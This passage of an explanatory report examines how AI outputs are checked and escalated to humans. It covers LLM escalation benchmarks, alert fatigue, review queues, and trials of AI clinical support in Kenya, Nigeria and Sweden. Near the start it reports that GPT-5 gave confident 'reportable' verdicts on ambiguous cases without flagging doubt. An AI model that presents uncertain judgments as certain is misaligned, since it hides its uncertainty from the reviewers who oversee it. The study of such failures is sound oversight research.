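GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were almost equally good at classifying complete reports, with 97.0% and 97.8% correct. But GPT-5 escalated only 20 of the ambiguous cases and classified 186 of the others as reportable. Those verdicts give no sign of doubt, so nobody knows to review them, even though reporting a doubtful event may seem cautious. Because ambiguous cases make up only 5% of the benchmark, GPT-5's handling of them lowered its overall accuracy by only three percentage points compared with GPT-5.5. A hospital that chose a model by overall accuracy could easily overlook this failure.

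The models also differed in how often they asked for missing facts. GPT-5.5 failed to ask in 16% of the cases that needed a question, and GPT-5 in 26%. The smaller version of HuatuoGPT-o1, a model trained for medical reasoning, failed to ask in 99.9%. Medical training evidently doesn't ensure that a model will notice missing information.

The main weakness of the escalation result is that the 257 ambiguous cases come from only 11 templates. A model that gets one template wrong can fail about 23 cases at once, so the exact scores might change a lot with a different set of templates. However, two patient-safety experts reviewed 30 of the ambiguous cases and agreed that all of them were ambiguous.

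### One case from trigger to feedback

A trigger only helps if someone then deals with the case. Suppose a customer writes to an electricity company's chatbot at 3 pm on a Friday. She has received notice that the company will cut off her supply at 9 am on Monday over an unpaid bill. She says that she has paid and that her father uses an oxygen machine at home. The chatbot can't find the payment.

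The missing payment alone might justify a few questions. But disconnection could endanger the father, who uses an oxygen machine, so the chatbot should escalate at once, however confident it is about the bill. The software immediately suspends the disconnection and sends the case to Maria, the duty manager for vulnerable customers on that day's rota. If the case went to a shared inbox, everyone on the team could assume that someone else was handling it.

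Maria receives the customer's own words, the disconnection order, the payment records and everything the chatbot has told the customer. She also gets a note of what is still unknown, such as whether the machine has a battery. A summary alone might leave out the oxygen machine or turn "she says she has paid" into "she has paid". The chatbot's recommendation comes last so that Maria can form her own view first.

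Maria has until 5 pm to reply. The chatbot tells the customer this, assures her that her power will stay on in the meantime, and gives her a phone number in case anything changes. If Maria hasn't opened the case by 4 pm, it goes to her deputy. Maria can cancel the disconnection without asking the billing department. If she could only recommend cancelling it, the family might wait through the weekend for someone else to decide.

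If neither Maria nor her deputy answers, the disconnection stays suspended. The company might never be paid for those few days of electricity, but disconnecting by default could kill someone. Sometimes the safe default is to act. If the customer had written that the machine had stopped and her father was struggling to breathe, the chatbot should have told her to call an ambulance, without waiting for Maria.

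Maria finds that the customer had paid into an old account number. She cancels the disconnection, moves the payment, and records that the escalation was justified and that the chatbot should also have searched old accounts. The company can then fix the search and use the case to test future versions of the chatbot. Records like Maria's also give the company the known answers it needs to estimate *p* and *d*, if staff also check a random sample of the cases the chatbot didn't escalate.

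### Too many alerts

A trigger for a rare danger can produce mostly false alarms even if it is fairly accurate. Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 weekly chats involve the danger. If the trigger detects 90% of these and fires wrongly on 5% of the other chats, staff receive 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones.

People who receive mostly false alerts learn to dismiss them. In 2006, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of computerised prescribing and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Some of those alerts were probably irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss an important one.

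A less sensitive trigger can therefore protect more people. Suppose the company narrows its trigger so that it detects only 80% of the real dangers but fires wrongly on 1% of the other chats. Staff now receive 80 real alerts and 99 false ones a week. If they acted on 60% of the 90 real alerts before and act on 90% of the 80 now, the number of people they help rises from 54 to 72 a week. These response rates are invented, and the narrower trigger would be worse if staff attention hardly improved, so the company would have to measure how often staff act on real alerts under each trigger.

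### Queues and dead ends

Even justified escalations can exceed what staff can handle. If one reviewer can deal with an average of *μ* cases an hour and *λ* cases arrive, a standard formula for random arrivals gives the average time from a case's arrival to its completion:

time in hours = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

If a reviewer can handle 12 cases an hour and receives nine, each case takes an average of 20 minutes from arrival to completion, including the wait. The average rises to one hour with 11 arrivals an hour and to two hours with 11.5. With 12 or more, the backlog keeps growing. At 11.5 arrivals an hour, the reviewer is busy 96% of the time, which may look efficient to a manager, but a customer in danger can't wait two hours.

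When a queue is too long, the company should start with the cases where review saves the most money per minute, which are not necessarily the most doubtful ones. A review saves an average of *d* × *p* × *L*. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors. A ten-minute review of a case with a 5% chance of a £2,000 error saves £6 a minute. A two-minute review of a case with a 30% chance of a £50 error saves £4.50 a minute, so it should wait, even though the answer is six times as likely to be wrong. Cases with a deadline, like the disconnection, may still need to go first.

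In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned about bank chatbots that trapped customers in loops without offering a human representative. Companies can create this problem by judging a chatbot on the share of conversations it finishes without staff, because a customer who gives up in frustration then counts as a success, just like one who got the right answer.

A company can detect whether customers are failing to reach a person by counting how many ask for one and how many get through. Suppose 500 ask each week and 300 get through. The other 200 won't appear in any figures on reviewers' accuracy or waiting times, even if some of them had the most serious problems. Staff can also pose as customers and try to reach a person late at night, or with a problem that fits none of the chatbot's menu options.

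## What happened when checks and escalation were built into real work?

In Kenya, an AI check on clinicians' notes improved the written records, but a trial with nearly 10,000 patients could not show that more of them got better. In Nigeria, health workers' plans improved little after AI feedback, according to doctors who examined the same patients. In Sweden, an AI system that set how many radiologists should read each breast scan helped them find more cancers with far less work.

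In the Kenyan and Nigerian clinics, the AI checked the clinicians, the reverse of most arrangements described so far. The clinicians still had to judge whether its advice was good, and they often ignored good and bad advice alike.

### Penda Health's traffic lights

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that are open day and night and see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Clinical officers treat patients of all ages, usually with no specialist to ask. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda added an LLM called AI Consult to its record system to catch the officers' mistakes.

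In the original version, introduced in February 2024, officers had to click a button and choose what to get feedback on. Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases, gave 85 of the replies one of the top two marks out of five, and found none harmful. But officers used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. Relying on requests is also a basic weakness, because people who don't suspect a mistake have no reason to ask.

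In January 2025, Penda replaced it with a version that checks every visit. When an officer finishes a field, such as the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, without the patient's name. A green tick means no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still leave the decision unchanged.

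Penda took several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, when an officer acknowledged a red alert, the system checked the next section while it was still half-written and produced another red alert. Officers also paused in case an alert was coming, until Penda added the green tick.

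Penda set the alert thresholds by describing each colour in the prompt and giving examples. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. Gaps in the patient's medical history also triggered red at first, but this happened so often that Penda relaxed the rule. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take. Changes like these prevent alert overload, but they also stop the tool from flagging a clinic's usual practices, including any bad ones.

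### Getting staff to act on the alerts

On 30 January 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. It ran silently for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which at least one part of the record was still red at its last check.

At first the alerts made almost no difference, and both groups left 35–40% of visits in red. Penda's staff watched officers at work and found that replies arrived too slowly when many people used the system at once. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. Some officers also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so even a fast alert came too late.

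In March, Penda began to coach the officers. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and clinical leaders went through real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Managers asked officers to write their notes during the visit. Each officer also saw their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their colleagues'.

The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Officers with the tool also made fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which at least one part of the record was red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while for the other officers it stayed at 45–50%. But the officers who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

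These rates measure only how the AI rated the record. An officer can clear a red alert by changing the treatment, but sometimes adding a sentence to the notes is enough. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. Somebody other than the AI had to judge whether care had improved.

### Fewer errors on paper

Korom and colleagues had 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rate a random sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors worked from the records and did not know which officers had the tool, or that the study concerned an AI tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from one to five, and a one or two counted as an error. The table gives the results for the seven weeks after the coaching began.

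| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with the tool | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

These figures imply that with the tool, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. The doctors still found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the AI's last verdict on the treatment was green, compared with 68% where it was red.

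The doctors often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this tends to hide a real difference between groups, so it is unlikely to explain the improvement. A more serious concern is that the doctors saw only the notes, so an officer who gave the same care as another but wrote it up more fully would probably get better marks.

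The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in February, before the coaching, and could have been due to chance. The later improvement suggests that coaching helped, but Penda also made the tool faster and adjusted its prompts in February, and it didn't randomly assign officers to receive coaching. The study therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from coaching.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study, advised on the tool's development, selected the doctors and took part in the analysis. Several of the study's authors work for OpenAI and most of the others for Penda, so both organisations had an interest in a good result. Because the doctors didn't know which visits involved the AI, this interest could not easily have affected their marks. The reported total of 39,849 visits seems to be wrong. The paper's table adds up to 39,579, and OpenAI gives 20,859 visits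 for the AI group where the table has 20,589. The difference is too small to matter for the results.

The improvement came with longer visits, a median of 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

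Penda's safety reports from the same period include the death of an infant who had come in with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the officer saw them, because red alerts did not appear reliably in the first weeks. Another patient, a young adult with chest pain, died after seeing an officer in the comparison group. The tool had generated red alerts for that visit but did not show them to the officer.

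### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a larger test of the tool's effect on patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool, but had no role in designing or analysing the trial.

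The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned the patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient's officer was in.

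Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool reduced the odds of failure by 23%. The adjustment can reverse the result because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. For example, the clinic in Zimmerman had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other. If a clinic like that has sicker patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look less effective than it is.

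The adjusted estimate is therefore the better one, but its uncertainty ranges from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Readers could easily miss that there were slightly more failures with the tool.

The records improved again. In a sample of 2,000 visits, officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for each of diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of notes. But the trial found no clear difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics or malaria drugs correctly, or in how they handled high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, while the LLM cost about 4 cents.

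The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They considered the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice was justified in only 28%. Underreliance was therefore a much bigger problem than overreliance, at least for the most serious alerts. Penda had introduced coaching and rankings in March to encourage use of the tool, but the trial added no incentives of its own.

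The timing may have hidden some of the benefit too. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended and assigned the officers to groups again, so some of those in the comparison group had probably been using the tool the week before. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, the two groups would differ less.

### Why better notes need not mean healthier patients

Most patients in primary care recover whatever the officer does. A cold, for example, goes away even if the officer writes the wrong prescription. Some errors, such as overlooking high blood pressure, cause harm too late for a 14-day study to detect. Others harm people besides the patient, as when unnecessary antibiotics encourage resistant bacteria.

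Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard a sign of a congenital defect, which a specialist confirmed. Without the alert, she said, the boy would have gone home. His cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and the visit might then have counted as a success in a trial like this one.

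Patients' behaviour can also mislead researchers. In the study by Korom and colleagues, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Perhaps patients who expect medicine are satisfied when they get it. Researchers who judged care by how many patients went elsewhere would then mistake inappropriate prescribing for better care.

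Even when errors cause treatment failures, preventing those errors can lower the overall failure rate only slightly. Suppose the tool prevents seven treatment errors in every 100 visits, roughly as Korom and colleagues found, and one in 35 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within 14 days. The failure rate then falls by 0.2 percentage points, from 2.0% to 1.8%.

A standard formula shows how many patients a trial needs to detect such a change. Let *p*₁ be the failure rate without the tool and *p*₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance,

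patients in each group = 11.8 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 11.8 includes the trial's allowance for patients of the same officer tending to have similar results, which makes each extra patient less informative.

| Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.0% | about 7,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.5% | about 32,000 |
| 2.0% | 1.8% | about 220,000 |

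Agweyu and colleagues planned for the effect in the top row and aimed for 9,000 patients to allow for dropouts. Halving the failure rate would be remarkable, since many failures have nothing to do with the officer's decisions. Their best estimate of the actual effect was about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, close to the middle row, so the trial had less than a third of the patients it needed to detect an effect of that size. They estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest changes in rarer events such as deaths and hospital admissions. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave Michigan Public a figure of about 139,000.

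The result is therefore compatible with a modest benefit or none, but a large effect in either direction is unlikely. The reviewers linked none of the serious adverse events to the tool, but a trial of this size could easily miss a harm that affects one patient in several thousand.

### Nigeria: drafting a plan first

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a working paper not yet peer reviewed, addressed the problem of judging care from notes alone. At two private clinics in Kano, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a full plan, received feedback on it from an LLM, and then revised it or left it unchanged. A doctor at the clinic then examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards, the doctor rated both versions of the plan without being told which one followed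 the LLM's feedback.

The health workers said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The doctors had found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, but that share fell by only about one percentage point in the revised plans, which could be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed medicine or instruction, and slightly more likely to include a useless test.

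Laboratory results also showed little benefit. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. After the AI's feedback, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was a saving. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one test of each kind was positive.

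A health worker also dropped one malaria test that would have been positive. The AI had advised making sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker kept the malaria drug in the plan without the test.

Three academic doctors then reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, mostly cases where the on-site doctor had seen a high risk of harm or a large change between versions. The academics judged that the feedback reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The on-site doctors judged the same plans and saw a reduction of four points, which was not statistically significant.

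Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI recommended more care. The academics had more training and may have been better at judging long-term risks. The on-site doctors had met the patients and may have doubted that more aggressive treatment would work for them. The Penda studies' evidence of fewer errors also comes from doctors reading notes, so a bedside check at Penda might well have found a smaller improvement. This study doesn't refute the Penda evidence, because it involved different staff, clinics and a different tool, and its 59 patients were not a random sample.

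Writing a plan first was supposed to help the health workers treat the AI's feedback as a second opinion. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the AI's recommendations by whether they would move the plan closer to the doctor's or further from it. The health workers followed 37% of those that would have moved it closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. They were hardly filtering the advice, although the researchers had warned them that it might be wrong.

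The doctor's plan is an imperfect standard, since the AI may sometimes have been right when the doctor was wrong. The health workers also knew that the doctor would treat the patient, so their own mistakes would have no consequences. And because no group saw the AI's advice before writing a plan, the study can't show whether drafting first made the health workers more or less discerning.

### Sweden: one reader or two

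Breast screening in Sweden traditionally has two radiologists read every woman's images. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI system could decide which images need both. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI-supported group and 52,872 in the standard screening group, all enrolled between April 2021 and December 2022.

In the AI group, the system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images. Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations* reproduces an example in which the radiologists read a score-10 examination first without these marks and then with them. The marks drew attention to a 5 mm cancer.

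*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), reported the trial's final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew in the meantime. The workload figure in the table comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

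| | AI-supported | Two radiologists for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* highlights the 12% fall in interval cancers. That fall could be due to chance, because the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed only to show that AI support was not more than 20% worse, which it did. The increase in cancers found at screening is much better established.

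How much the women gained is less clear. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so finding them early may have made treatment easier. Some might never have caused trouble, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. As Sánchez points out, the trial measured neither such overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

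The AI both chose the number of readers and marked the images, so we can't tell from the trial how much each contributed. The saving in work came mainly from choosing the number of readers, which cut the readings per woman from two to about 1.1. Radiologists gave their extra attention to the images with the highest risk. The trial therefore tested on real people the kind of risk-based review that the calculation for a company's 10,000 weekly outputs supported.

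### Comparing the designs

| | AI Consult on request | AI Consult in the background | Kano clinics | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges first? | Clinical officer | Clinical officer | Health worker, who writes a full plan | AI system, which scores the images |
| What triggers a second look? | The officer's own request | A yellow or red alert | Nothing in particular, as every plan gets feedback | A risk score of 10 |
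| Who takes it? | The same officer | The same officer | The same health worker | A second radiologist |
| Who can overrule the AI? | The officer | The officer, even after a red alert | The health worker | The radiologists |
| What did researchers measure? | The quality of 100 AI replies | Errors in notes, then treatment failure | Ratings by on-site doctors, laboratory results and a review of notes | Cancers found at screening and afterwards |

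The background version of AI Consult shows that more people see a check when it runs automatically than when they have to press a button. Improving their decisions is harder. At Penda, the alerts had almost no effect until managers began to follow up on them, and in Kano, the feedback changed many plans without improving them much.

MASAI had the best results but also the easiest conditions. The radiologists saw the same images as the AI and had one question to answer, which a biopsy could settle. A clinical officer faces hundreds of possible illnesses and may not have written down the fact that matters. When Abaluck and colleagues gave the LLM the doctors' own observations instead of the health workers', its advice on tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's. The trials therefore can't show that MASAI's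 design would work as well in a general clinic.

Who handles a warning could still matter there. In MASAI, a high score brings in another qualified person. At Penda, a red alert goes back to the officer whose decision triggered it, who may be busy and already convinced the decision was right. The alert is a check but not an escalation path, because nobody with more authority hears about the case if the officer dismisses the alert.

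Penda could send unresolved red alerts to a senior clinician. It has about 400,000 visits a year, or 1,100 a day. If officers left 20% of those visits in red, the senior clinician would receive about 220 cases a day, which would take more than 18 hours to review at five minutes each. A rule limited to the most dangerous findings, such as low oxygen in an infant, would take far less time, but neither Penda study tested one.
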